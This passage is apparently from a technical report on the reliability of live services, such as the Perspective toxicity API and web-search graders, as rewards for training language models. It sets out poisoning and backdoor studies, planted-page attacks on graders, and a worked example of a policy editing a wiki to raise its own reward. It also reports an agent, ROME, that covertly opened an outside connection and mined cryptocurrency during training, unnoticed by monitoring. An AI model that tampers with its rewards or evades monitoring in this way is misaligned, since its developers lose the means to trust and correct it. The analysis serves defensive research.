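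Perspective appealed to researchers because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and didn't require users to prepare the text. Hartmann and colleagues also mention Google's reputation and the timing of the launch, which followed a surge in online abuse. Perspective's popularity then became another reason to use it. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues used it to build *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of 100,000 web sentences for testing language models, and anyone who wanted comparable results had to use the same scores.

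Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. The review has no category for training rewards, so it doesn't show how common that use was. Most of what researchers know about Perspective comes from measurement, and they often have to infer its effects as a reward.

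### Filtering out toxic text

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested several ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic, none of which used reinforcement learning. One was to remove web pages from the training data if Perspective scored them above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. They also had a separate classifier choose among up to four outputs, and tried steering the model away from toxic text as it wrote.

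Measured by Perspective's scores, these methods worked extremely well. The original model continued each harmless sentence opening 25 times, and for 44% of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic. The strictest data filter reduced this to 17%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 1%.

The team then had people rate 300 samples from each version, with at least three raters per sample. Average toxicity also fell by human judgement, so the improvement was real. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored as very likely to be toxic to be non-toxic. Of the outputs scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

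As toxic texts become rarer, false positives make up more of a classifier's flags. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, 500 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 90% of the toxic texts and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 450 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 texts are toxic, the same classifier, with the same error rates, flags 9 toxic texts and about 100 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct.

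If such a classifier supplied the reward, the later stages of training would mostly discourage harmless text. Once the policy had almost stopped writing toxic text, with little reward left to gain there, it could still raise its reward by never mentioning gay people.

The filtered models also became worse at predicting text about and by minority groups. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards it did worse on both, but the decline was larger for women. Among ethnic groups, the decline was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. It was also larger for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) likewise found that detoxified models were worse at continuing text in African-American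 English and tended to avoid mentioning minority identities.

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets as prompts for the most strictly filtered model. Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of the others. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 for the African-American English prompts and 0.04 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each. A reward based on Perspective would have penalised the model more for its continuations of African-American English, though people didn't find them more toxic.

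These experiments are only partial evidence about rewards. A data filter removes text before the model can learn from it, whereas a reward changes how often a trained model writes such text. A model trained with a reward might therefore stop writing in a dialect but still understand it.

### Quark trains on the score

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used Perspective as a reward in *Quark*. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on 85,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The model wrote continuations and Perspective scored them. The researchers then sorted all the text collected so far into five equal groups by score and put a different marker in front of the text from each group. The model learned to write the kind of text that followed each marker, while a penalty kept it close to the original model. To get inoffensive text from the finished model, a user supplied the marker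 for the least toxic group.

The table compares Quark with GPT-2 and three other methods. DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text, DExperts steers it with two additional models, and PPO is the standard reinforcement learning method described earlier. The last two columns come from people who compared one text from Quark with one from the other model.

| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 tries, by Perspective (%) | Raters found Quark less toxic (%) | Raters found the other model less toxic (%) |
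|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0 | 21 | 7 |
| DAPT | 36.0 | 12 | 12 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 14 | 10 |
| PPO | 4.4 | 12 | 12 |
| Quark | 3.5 | – | – |

Human raters agreed that Quark was less toxic than GPT-2. On these prompts it tied with DAPT and PPO, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found it less toxic than all the other models. It beat DAPT and PPO on a second set of prompts, taken from creative writing.

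The human test was too small to confirm or refute most of the improvement that Perspective reported, so the tie with DAPT is not strong evidence against Perspective's score for DAPT, which was ten times worse. A 36% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries means that only about 2% of individual texts are toxic, if the tries are independent. The raters compared at most 200 pairs, so they would have seen about four toxic texts from DAPT.

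Part of the gap may also come from changes in Perspective. Lu and colleagues ran PPO and Quark themselves and collected those scores between January and May 2022, but they copied the results for every other model from a 2021 paper. The comparison with PPO is therefore fairer.

One of their experiments shows that a higher reward can produce a worse model. When they trained only on the least toxic group of texts, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4% on validation data. But the text became much more repetitive, with the proportion of unique two-word sequences falling from 0.79 to 0.43. It was also considerably less natural, as measured with another language model.

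Lu and colleagues warned that their models inherit Perspective's biases. Their raters judged toxicity, relevance and fluency, so the results don't show whether Quark had learned to avoid particular groups or dialects.

### The same text gets a new score

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update or letting users choose a version. To measure what had changed, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 and compared the results with its published scores from 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). With a threshold of 0.5, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, as do Hartmann and colleagues, who repeat their figure. However, the published counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is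 a drop of 46%.

Many of the largest changes corrected obvious mistakes. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01. The opening words "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while a sentence containing the word "assloads" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. A policy trained on the 2020 scores could have learned to avoid writing about arthropods and to use unusual swear words. In these examples, retraining brought the reward closer to the quality it was meant to measure.

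Mixing old and new Perspective API scores distorted the toxicity rankings in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the scores of those already listed. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models had different results and 24 changed rank, some only because other models' scores had changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd, while the least toxic models hardly moved.

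Quark could have had the same problem within a single training run, because it kept old scores and sorted them together with new ones. If Perspective had changed partway through, Quark could have put a harmless sentence about arthropods in the most toxic group based on its old score and a nearly identical sentence in the least toxic group based on a new one. The model would then have learned to produce nearly the same text after opposite markers. Lees and colleagues published their paper on the new version of Perspective in February 2022, midway through Quark's scoring period, but Lu and colleagues don't say whether it changed during their run.

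Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that benchmark operators keep a control set of texts and rescore it each time they add a new model. If its scores had changed, the operators would need to rescore the older models too.

### Other faults, considered as rewards

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 80 English words, according to Hartmann and colleagues, who cite a 2023 study by Talas and Hutchings. Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention this limit. The limit would have made little difference on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where the standard test uses continuations of 20 tokens, but a modern chatbot's answer is often several times longer than 501 characters. If an answer was polite up to the limit and abusive after it, the policy would receive full reward, and the update would reinforce the abuse along with the polite opening.

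The bias against identity terms was visible early, when sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own tests. Suppose four replies are equally kind, but the two that mention that the user is gay score slightly higher for toxicity. If the rewards don't otherwise differ, dividing them by their standard deviation magnifies that small difference, and the policy would learn to leave out the word "gay".

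Perspective also flagged replies that argued against hate speech and missed hateful comments that take background knowledge to recognize. Using its scores as a training reward would have discouraged some replies a developer would want and allowed politely worded hostility.

Perspective's scores also differed by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. If a policy could answer in either language, the insult would earn a reward of 0.90 in Hindi and 0.03 in English. If every rollout in a group were in Hindi, the group-relative advantage would still separate the insult from polite replies that reliably scored 0.02, but often not from polite replies that varied between 0.02 and 0.15. Jigsaw may have reduced the gap between Hindi and English since the 2021 study, because the new multilingual model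 came later and its training data included Hindi. But *Toxic Bias*, published in 2025, found that Perspective still scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages, and the result held across translations.

These studies show that the faults existed, but none of them trained a policy to exploit the faults. The effects on training follow from how rewards work.

### One tool in several roles

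Hartmann and colleagues argue that using Perspective at several stages did the most damage. Researchers labeled training data with its scores, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the models. If Perspective wrongly scored a dialect as toxic, the models learned to avoid the dialect and got better grades for doing so. The final grades can't reveal this kind of error because Perspective makes the same error when grading.

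Quark, for example, used Perspective as both the reward and the main test. *RealToxicityPrompts* had already used Perspective to select its sentences and to decide which prompts were non-toxic. Only Quark's human ratings were made without Perspective. Welbl and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using a different classifier to choose outputs. However, they trained it on comments from a dataset published by Jigsaw researchers, so it may have shared some of Perspective's errors.

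The argument explains how errors can stay hidden, but not how large they were. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. The human ratings from DeepMind are the best check available, and they suggest that detoxification made real progress, but less than Perspective's scores indicated.

Perspective may also look worse than its competitors because Jigsaw published datasets, technical papers and evidence of its own model's bias, and ran a public competition to reduce that bias. Hartmann and colleagues point out that closed services without such records could be just as flawed. A developer can't infer from this case how often other scoring services have these faults.

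### What remains after the closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets and released about 5.9 million results. Each record has six scores and the date of the query, but not the text, which users must get from the original dataset. The scores date from May to August 2026, so researchers can use them to compare a replacement with Perspective as it was in its last months. Researchers can't use them to recover the version used to train Quark, and the scores don't provide rewards for text that a new policy generates.

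Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor. They had measurement in mind, but at least six apply directly to rewards.

| Requirement | What it would mean for a reward | Where Perspective fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The developer can record a version and use it again | Users couldn't choose a version |
| Validity | The operator states what the score measures and for which texts | Developers applied a tool for forum comments to chatbot outputs |
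| Multilinguality | The operator tests and reports each language separately | Scores differed sharply between Hindi and English |
| Independence | The tool that supplies rewards doesn't grade the result | Quark used Perspective for both |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the model, the data and the labelling | Researchers could measure biases but not trace their causes |
| Sustainability | Several institutions pay, so one can leave | The service depended on Jigsaw |

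According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available toxicity classifier meets both of the first two requirements. For example, OpenAI's moderation service is also free, and developers call it by a name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can point to a different model.

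## Who can change what the service says, and so what the model learns?

The operator of a service can change the reward. OpenAI decides which model answers a call to its moderation service, and Jigsaw decided when to retrain Perspective. When a grader searches the web, anyone who publishes a page can also affect the reward through the evidence the grader finds. The policy can do the same if its tools let it post or edit pages.

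*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into data poisoning, which changes the training data, and model poisoning, which changes the training procedure. A page planted for a live grader to find fits neither category well, because it leaves the developer's prompts and code unchanged. Inspecting them would therefore not reveal the attack.

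### From a planted page to a changed model

Suppose someone publishes a page with a false claim about a company, hoping that a model will learn to repeat it. With a grader like Meta's, four things have to happen for this to work. A search during training has to return the page, and the grader has to accept the claim because of it. The extra credit then has to raise the scores of rollouts that make the claim above those of rollouts that don't. Finally, this has to happen on enough prompts to change what the policy usually writes.

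Suppose 20 of 4,000 training prompts concern the company. If searches return the page for 60% of those prompts and the grader accepts it 80% of the time, the page corrupts about ten groups of rollouts (20 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 9.6) on each pass through the prompts. That is 0.24% of all groups but almost half of the groups about the company. The average reward would barely change, and an auditor who checked 100 groups at random would have a nearly 80% chance of missing all ten.

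Ten is an upper limit because it assumes that every accepted page changes the comparison within its group. Meta's policy answers from memory and never reads the page, so a rollout has to make the false claim unprompted. The page affects the comparison only when some of the four rollouts make the claim and others don't. If none makes it, the grader never searches for it, and if all four do, they get the same credit.

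| Chance that a rollout makes the false claim | Chance that a group of four is mixed | Corrupted groups per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 88% | 8.4 |

A planted page therefore works best when it supports a mistake the policy already makes fairly often. A policy that searches before it answers is more vulnerable, because the same page can supply the claim and later confirm it.

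Getting the grader to accept a false claim may not be enough to make training favour it, either. If two rollouts give the right date for an event and two give a wrong one, a pass-or-fail grader should return 1, 1, 0 and 0. A page that supports the wrong date changes these rewards to 1, 1, 1 and 1, so every advantage is zero and training favours neither date. For training to favour the wrong date, the grader must also reject the right one. That is easiest to achieve on obscure subjects, where searches often find too little to confirm a true claim.

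The owner of the only page that confirms a true claim can make the claim fail verification by taking the page down. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all research on poisoning concerns inserted or substituted text, and they call deletion understudied.

The effect on each answer is smaller with a reward that counts claims. One extra supported claim in an answer with 23 claims raises Meta's precision term by 1/24, or about 0.04. If rewards within the group have a standard deviation of 0.1, that adds roughly 0.4 to the rollout's advantage. This shifts the update towards the false claim even if the order of the four rollouts stays the same.

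Theory gives some reason to doubt that altering a modest number of rewards can always redirect training. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who changes the rewards a learner receives. The attack succeeds if the learner adopts the attacker's chosen behaviour in nearly all of T rounds while the total size of the changes grows more slowly than T. The attacker changes only the rewards for other behaviours, so the changes almost stop once the learner has switched.

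They proved that this attack works on some tasks and can't work on others, at least when the reward is a linear function of an action's features. For example, if the chosen action's features lie exactly halfway between those of two alternatives, its reward is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed both. Language models are not linear in this way, and the result doesn't show which training prompts would resist an attack. However, this attacker can see and edit every reward, while a publisher controls only a page.

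### Do searches return planted text, and do models accept it?

The best figures on retrieval come from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). A deep-research agent turns one question into many searches and writes a report from the results. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open agents, which searched Google through Serper, as the Meta grader does. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, mostly Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for differently worded questions.

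Whenever an agent's searches returned a chosen page, Zhang and colleagues' software added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to the text the agent received. It did not change the page on the live web. The table gives the results for agents that read only search snippets, with one altered page per topic.

| Agent | Runs that received the altered text (%) | Reports that mentioned the invented name (%) |
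|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 21.7 |

The team chose the page that each agent had retrieved most often on each topic, so a page picked without that knowledge would do worse. On weight-loss supplements, none of the agents received the altered text. The simulation also assumes that moderators would leave the addition in place and that Google would show it in the snippet.

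After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of forums about medical supplements reported that people were already posting this kind of content. The team then tested 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM received the altered text for 21.5% of them. In 10% of its reports, it recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

These figures measure what happens when someone uses an agent. No model's parameters changed, so the figures are only rough evidence about the first two steps of the chain, and no evidence about the later ones. A grader uses a specific claim as its query rather than a general question, and a page written around that claim might match it unusually well. The 60% in the illustrative count is therefore plausible for a well-placed page, but nobody has measured it for a training grader.

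Agents often accept misleading text once they have it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) added one misleading document to the material available to several agents, and the share of reports that endorsed the document's false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Adding more documents made little difference, but *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) found that repetition mattered. In its main comparison, one false page overturned 29% to 48% of the answers that search agents had previously got right, while eight paraphrased copies overturned 58% to 66%.

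The difference may come from how the copies reached the agents. The agents in *EchoSpec* received only three passages per search, so eight copies could push the real evidence out of the results. Among runs that did retrieve the real evidence, agents gave in about as often with eight copies (25% to 34%) as with one (27% to 39%). A grader that keeps ten results has more room for real evidence, but someone who can fill several of those places could still push it out.

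*EchoSpec* also shows that training can make a policy easier to mislead even if nobody tampers with the reward. Search-R1, an agent trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia, was misled by the false copies four to five percentage points more often than the model it started from. Its training rewarded any matching answer, however the agent had found it, and gave zero both for wrong answers and for declining to answer. In tests with the relevant evidence deleted, training another model this way cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

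Automated fact-checkers resemble training graders more closely than research agents do. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked two fact-checkers that split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. Splitting the claim gives some protection against planted pages. For example, one claim was that Sean Connery had refused by letter to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted page about the letter doesn't help the attacker much if the system also searches for who first published the story, because that search leads to a satirical website.

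The attack in *Fact2Fiction* targeted each of the smaller questions with planted evidence, which made its success rate between 8.9% and 21.2% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. Meta's grader runs a single search per claim, so it lacks even the protection of splitting a claim into smaller questions. However, the attack also exploited the written explanations that fact-checkers give with their verdicts, and a developer has no reason to publish a training grader's explanations.

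Search snippets are another way to manipulate what a grader sees. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes pages whose metadata contains a claim that is missing from the body. A search engine can use that metadata for its snippet, and a grader that reads only snippets can't detect the mismatch.

### Poisoned data and the missing experiment

Outsiders can also influence a model through the text it first learns from, and this route is much better documented. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two methods. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address can change its content after the list is published. Wikipedia's articles are periodically copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when an article will be copied and edit it just before.

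An edit of that kind only has to last until Wikipedia makes the copy, while a page aimed at a live grader has to stay up and keep its ranking for the whole run. But if the developer doesn't store a copy of the page, the publisher can restore the original afterwards, and an auditor will find no evidence of the change.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 paper on pretraining, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. That number doesn't apply to rewards, because pretraining teaches a model to imitate the poisoned text, whereas a reward can only strengthen or weaken something the policy has already written.

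Later training with a clean reward doesn't necessarily remove the damage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text of which 0.1% linked a trigger to a harmful command. They then trained the models to act as agents, using only clean data. With one type of trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after supervised training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

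Poisoned web pages can also enter training through recorded examples. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model browsing websites, then train a smaller "student" model to imitate it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in some of the pages and tool responses that a teacher received. The teacher sometimes followed them and sent private information to an outside server, and the student learned to do the same.

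| | Web browsing | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the training examples | 2.3% | 5% |
| Untrained student obeyed the hidden instructions | 41% | 17% |
| Trained student obeyed them | 92% | 100% |

In the browsing experiment, another model had scored the records and kept only the good ones, so the poisoned examples had passed a kind of grader. Boisvert and colleagues also trained a poisoned tool-using model further with GRPO on clean tasks. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but it still leaked information 99.6% of the time when the trigger appeared. The reward depended only on completing the task, so it did not discourage the leak.

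Other experiments involve the reward more directly. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted a trigger using a small number of poisoned training examples that rewarded harmful answers and penalized refusals. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn from users' upvotes and downvotes. An attacker could ask a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvote the false one. A few hundred such votes were enough to plant false facts that the model later repeated in other contexts.

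The random choice solves the problem of mixed groups because the attacker makes the model produce the false statement about half the time, which gives the votes something to reinforce. Someone who publishes a web page can't do this because they don't control the training prompts.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a demonstration of an outsider changing a language model by planting pages for a live grader to find. In *LLM Hypnosis* an outsider corrupts the feedback, but no web service is involved. Each step of the chain is plausible, and experiments support the first two in settings outside training. It is unknown how many corrupted groups it would take to change a policy. There is also little research on protection. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences target instructions injected while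 an agent is working, with less attention to poisoning.

### What an operator can do

An operator can influence every query, whereas a publisher can influence a query only if the search returns their page. In the closest experiment to a hostile operator, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) ran a server that answered a model's questions during reinforcement learning, and tested whether the server could change the model (*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*).

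They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on data that included examples of sending questions to the server, but afterwards the model almost never did so. Then they trained it with ordinary GRPO on clean questions with a correct answer key. The server returned right answers, so rollouts that used it earned more reward. No rollout called the server for 144 steps, but by step 300 nearly all did. On questions unlike those in training, the share of rollouts that called it reached about 20%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the share ended at about 98% on training questions and 13% on the others.

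In another run, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, with an instruction to the model to copy it. On 103 separate questions about printers, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the rate of insecure code rose from 6% to 72%.

This gets around a protection that many developers rely on. Lai's team left the server's text out of the update, as *DeepResearcher* did with retrieved pages. But once the policy had copied the recommendation into its answer, those words counted as the policy's own output, and the reward for the correct answer reinforced them too. The brand experiment failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model refused to copy the advertisement, although it still learned to call the server.

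The attack did not tamper with the reward, but it did require poisoned fine-tuning first. When the fine-tuning was poisoned less heavily, the model never began to use the server. A search engine's operator wouldn't need that step, because the developer deliberately teaches the policy to search. But ordinary search results seldom contain a complete correct answer with an instruction attached, so Lai and colleagues' figures probably overstate the effect of an advertisement among search results.

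An operator could also influence a reward without meaning to. Search engines have to rank pages, and many sell placement. If a policy recommends one of two equally good products, and paid placement moves pages supporting the first slightly higher, a grader might accept claims about the first 65% of the time and claims about the second 60% of the time. The difference would not be noticeable in a few answers, but after about 750 rollouts for each product it is twice its standard error, and a run with 4,000 prompts and four rollouts per prompt produces 16,000. Removing labelled advertisements, as *SearchArt* does, would not help if payment had affected the ordinary ranking.

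Operators can also respond differently to programs than to people, as Google apparently did when it returned false results to automated visitors. An operator who can identify a customer by its account could change the responses for that customer alone.

An operator can learn from the queries which subjects a developer is training on, because a run like Meta's sends Google enough claims to reveal them. Publishers see only the visits to their own pages, and a grader that reads search snippets doesn't visit those pages.

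### Prediction markets as graders

A prediction market lets people bet on future events. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens might trade at 40 cents, which traders read as a 40% chance. A developer who wants a model to forecast well could reward it for matching the market's price, without waiting to see whether the event happens.

If the reward depends on a prediction market's price, anyone with money can change it by trading. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated pricing rule, pushing the price up from p to q costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars, where b measures how much trade the market can absorb. With b at 1,000, raising the price from 0.40 to 0.60 costs $405. The buyer gets contracts in return, so if the true chance is 40%, the expected loss is about $81.

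Suppose a purchase moves the market price from 0.40 to 0.60, and the reward is 1 minus the squared distance between the forecast and the price. The reward for a forecast of 0.40 then falls from 1 to 0.96, while the reward for a forecast of 0.60 rises from 0.96 to 1. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back. They may do so within minutes in a busy market, but in a quiet one the wrong price could last for days.

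Waiting for the outcome avoids this problem, but then somebody has to decide what happened, and a market often names in advance the source that will settle this. If a bet on whether an army has entered a town depends on an online map, whoever can edit the map can decide the bet. A bettor who tampered with the map for money would also corrupt the reward of any model trained on that market, perhaps without knowing that the model existed.

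### When the policy can change its own evidence

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can change the program that calculates the reward or the information that the program receives. Live services make the second more likely, because some of that information is on public websites. In the notation used earlier, R = g(x, y, S_t(q)), the service's response S_t(q) now depends partly on what the policy has done.

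An agent might be able to edit a wiki that its grader searches. For example, suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but the agent answers 1931 in all four rollouts, and in one of them it also changes the date on the wiki to 1931. If the grader checks that rollout after the edit and the other three before it, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The rollout with the edit gets an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces both the wrong date and the edit.

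If the grader checks all four rollouts after the edit, they all score 1 and the group contributes nothing to the update. But the wiki is still wrong, so the next time the question comes up, rollouts that say 1931 will score higher than rollouts that say 1932, whether or not they edit anything. Depending on the timing, training teaches the policy to tamper or to repeat the error. Either could start with an edit made by chance, without any planning by the policy.

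*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. GRPO gives a rollout credit only for its own reward, so it doesn't directly reinforce an edit whose benefit comes the following week. However, the paper's small simulations showed that an outer layer of selection can restore the incentive to cause such shifts. The simulations trained several learners side by side and regularly copied the more successful ones, which could favour learners that had made their own later inputs easier.

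A developer who trains several versions of a policy and keeps the one with the highest live reward makes a similar selection. One tested remedy is to rotate the learners between environments, so that none consistently benefits from its own changes. Versions that share one public wiki automatically get some of this protection, because an edit by one can raise the rewards of all.

The same feedback can also happen slowly, when users post a model's answers online, search engines index them, and a grader for the next model finds them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. They proved that repeated retraining converges if the measure of error is sufficiently well-behaved and each change in the model changes the data little enough. The resulting model fits the data it helped create, but it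 may still be inaccurate.

A simple calculation illustrates this. Before any model writes about a subject, 10% of the pages support a false claim. Each new model makes the claim as often as the pages support it, and its published answers add to the support:

next share = 0.10 + b × current share

Here b is the strength of the feedback. If b is 0.5, the share settles at 20%, twice its original level, and if b is 0.9, it climbs towards 100%. Real values of b are unknown and surely differ between subjects. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain machine-written text, so some feedback is possible. However, nobody has traced a change in a training reward to a model's own published answers.

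The obvious fix is to give the policy read-only access. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) states the general principle for programs that confirm security flaws: an attacker can forge a confirmation to the extent that the decision depends on data the attacker can write. Moving the deciding value to where the attacker couldn't change it cut successful forgeries from 97% to 0% across 1,932 attacked cases. Read-only access is simple for an agent like *DeepResearcher*, which searches the web and reads pages, and it rules out the wiki example entirely.

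Read-only access is much harder to maintain for an agent that has to act. The agent in *OpenWebRL* operates real websites, and it can't learn to complete a form without typing in it. The judge then reads screenshots of pages that the agent has just changed. A developer can give such an agent practice accounts and keep it away from the sites its grader searches, but has to take the same precautions for every new website.

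Even a policy that can only search may affect the service a little, because some search engines adjust rankings and suggestions based on what people search for and click on. Read-only access also doesn't stop a policy from learning habits specific to the service, or stop users from publishing the model's answers after release.

The restriction also has to work in practice. Lai and colleagues point to ROME, an agent from Alibaba that opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during reinforcement learning and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Monitoring of the training run did not detect this, and Alibaba found out from its cloud firewall's alerts.

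## Would a frozen copy or a simulated service do as well?

Read-only access stops a policy from editing its evidence, but search engines and website owners can still change it. To prevent that, a developer has to stop using the live service in training. The developer can instead save a few web pages for each prompt, keep a fixed collection of documents with its own search tool, have a language model imitate the service, or design a reward that needs no search during training.

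### Pages saved for each prompt

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues used Google only while preparing their data. They sent each prompt's reference response to Google as a query, saved up to ten of the resulting pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, BM25 picked the eight passages from those pages that best matched the policy's answer. Another language model then compared the whole answer with the passages. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

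In the earlier notation, the reward becomes R = g(x, y, C(x)), where C(x) is the set of pages saved for prompt x. These pages don't depend on the date or the policy's wording. An awkwardly phrased claim can still change which passages BM25 picks from them, but not which pages Google returns.

According to the paper's introduction, this reward cut hallucination in long-form writing from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a continuous reward like Meta's. Those figures cover only biographies, one of two long-form tests. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on both tests and its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the general quality of answers.

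| Training reward | Hallucination, biographies (%) | Hallucination, WildHallucination (%) | Average (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Continuous | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Pass or fail | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

The pass-or-fail reward did much better on general quality, but on the second hallucination test the two rewards were practically tied. Both used the saved pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether saved pages work as well as live search.

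The Meta grader rejects a true claim when its search finds nothing about it. Looking for contradictions instead avoids this problem, but lets a false claim pass when the saved pages don't cover the subject. This can happen because those pages match the reference response, and the policy may write about something else. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, so a reference response could also contain a mistake and bring back pages that repeat it.

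The policy can also avoid contradictions by saying less. This worked well on biographies, where claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). But when Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy switched to very short, uninformative answers.

### A fixed collection of documents

A single searchable collection can serve every prompt. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) split a 2019 copy of Wikipedia into more than 29 million passages of 100 words. A neural retriever returned three passages per query, and neither the passages nor the retriever changed during training.

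Knowing which passages contained the evidence for each training question made it possible to reward the particular search that found it. This reward raised the average F1 score on seven sets of questions from 51.3 to 54.3. As with tests on *BrowseComp-Plus*, a change in the search engine can't explain the gain.

Fixed collections go out of date, and so do their answer keys. *SearchGym* had a language model audit the questions used to train Search-R1, the agent that learned on stored Wikipedia. The model flagged 20.6% of the questions as faulty, including 12.8% whose answers change over time. For example, the answer key ranks India's economy seventh by size, while *SearchGym* gives fourth as the current answer.

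*SearchGym* blames such questions for unstable training but didn't test this by removing them. Search-R1 searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which may well agree with the old answer key. A policy searching the live web would be more likely to find the new answer and lose its reward. If the answer key is old, a collection of the same age is probably a better match than the live web.

*ProMMSearchAgent* has the most direct comparison between a fixed collection and live search. Its developers trained the same model twice with identical settings, except that one run searched Google through Serper and the other searched a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. On five sets of questions, the model trained on live search averaged about 50.7% and the other about 48.8%, a difference of 1.88 percentage points. The thirteenfold speed difference mentioned earlier covers only tool calls. The difference in total training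 time must have been smaller, because both runs also had to generate text and update the model.

The paper concludes that the agent learned a general search skill and did not adapt to one engine, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Each copy trained for a single pass through 6,549 examples, or about 51 updates, and habits specific to an engine may take longer to form. Both copies also used image-search results saved from Google beforehand, so only their text searches differed. The paper compares the copies' accuracy but not their queries, where such habits would be easiest to see.

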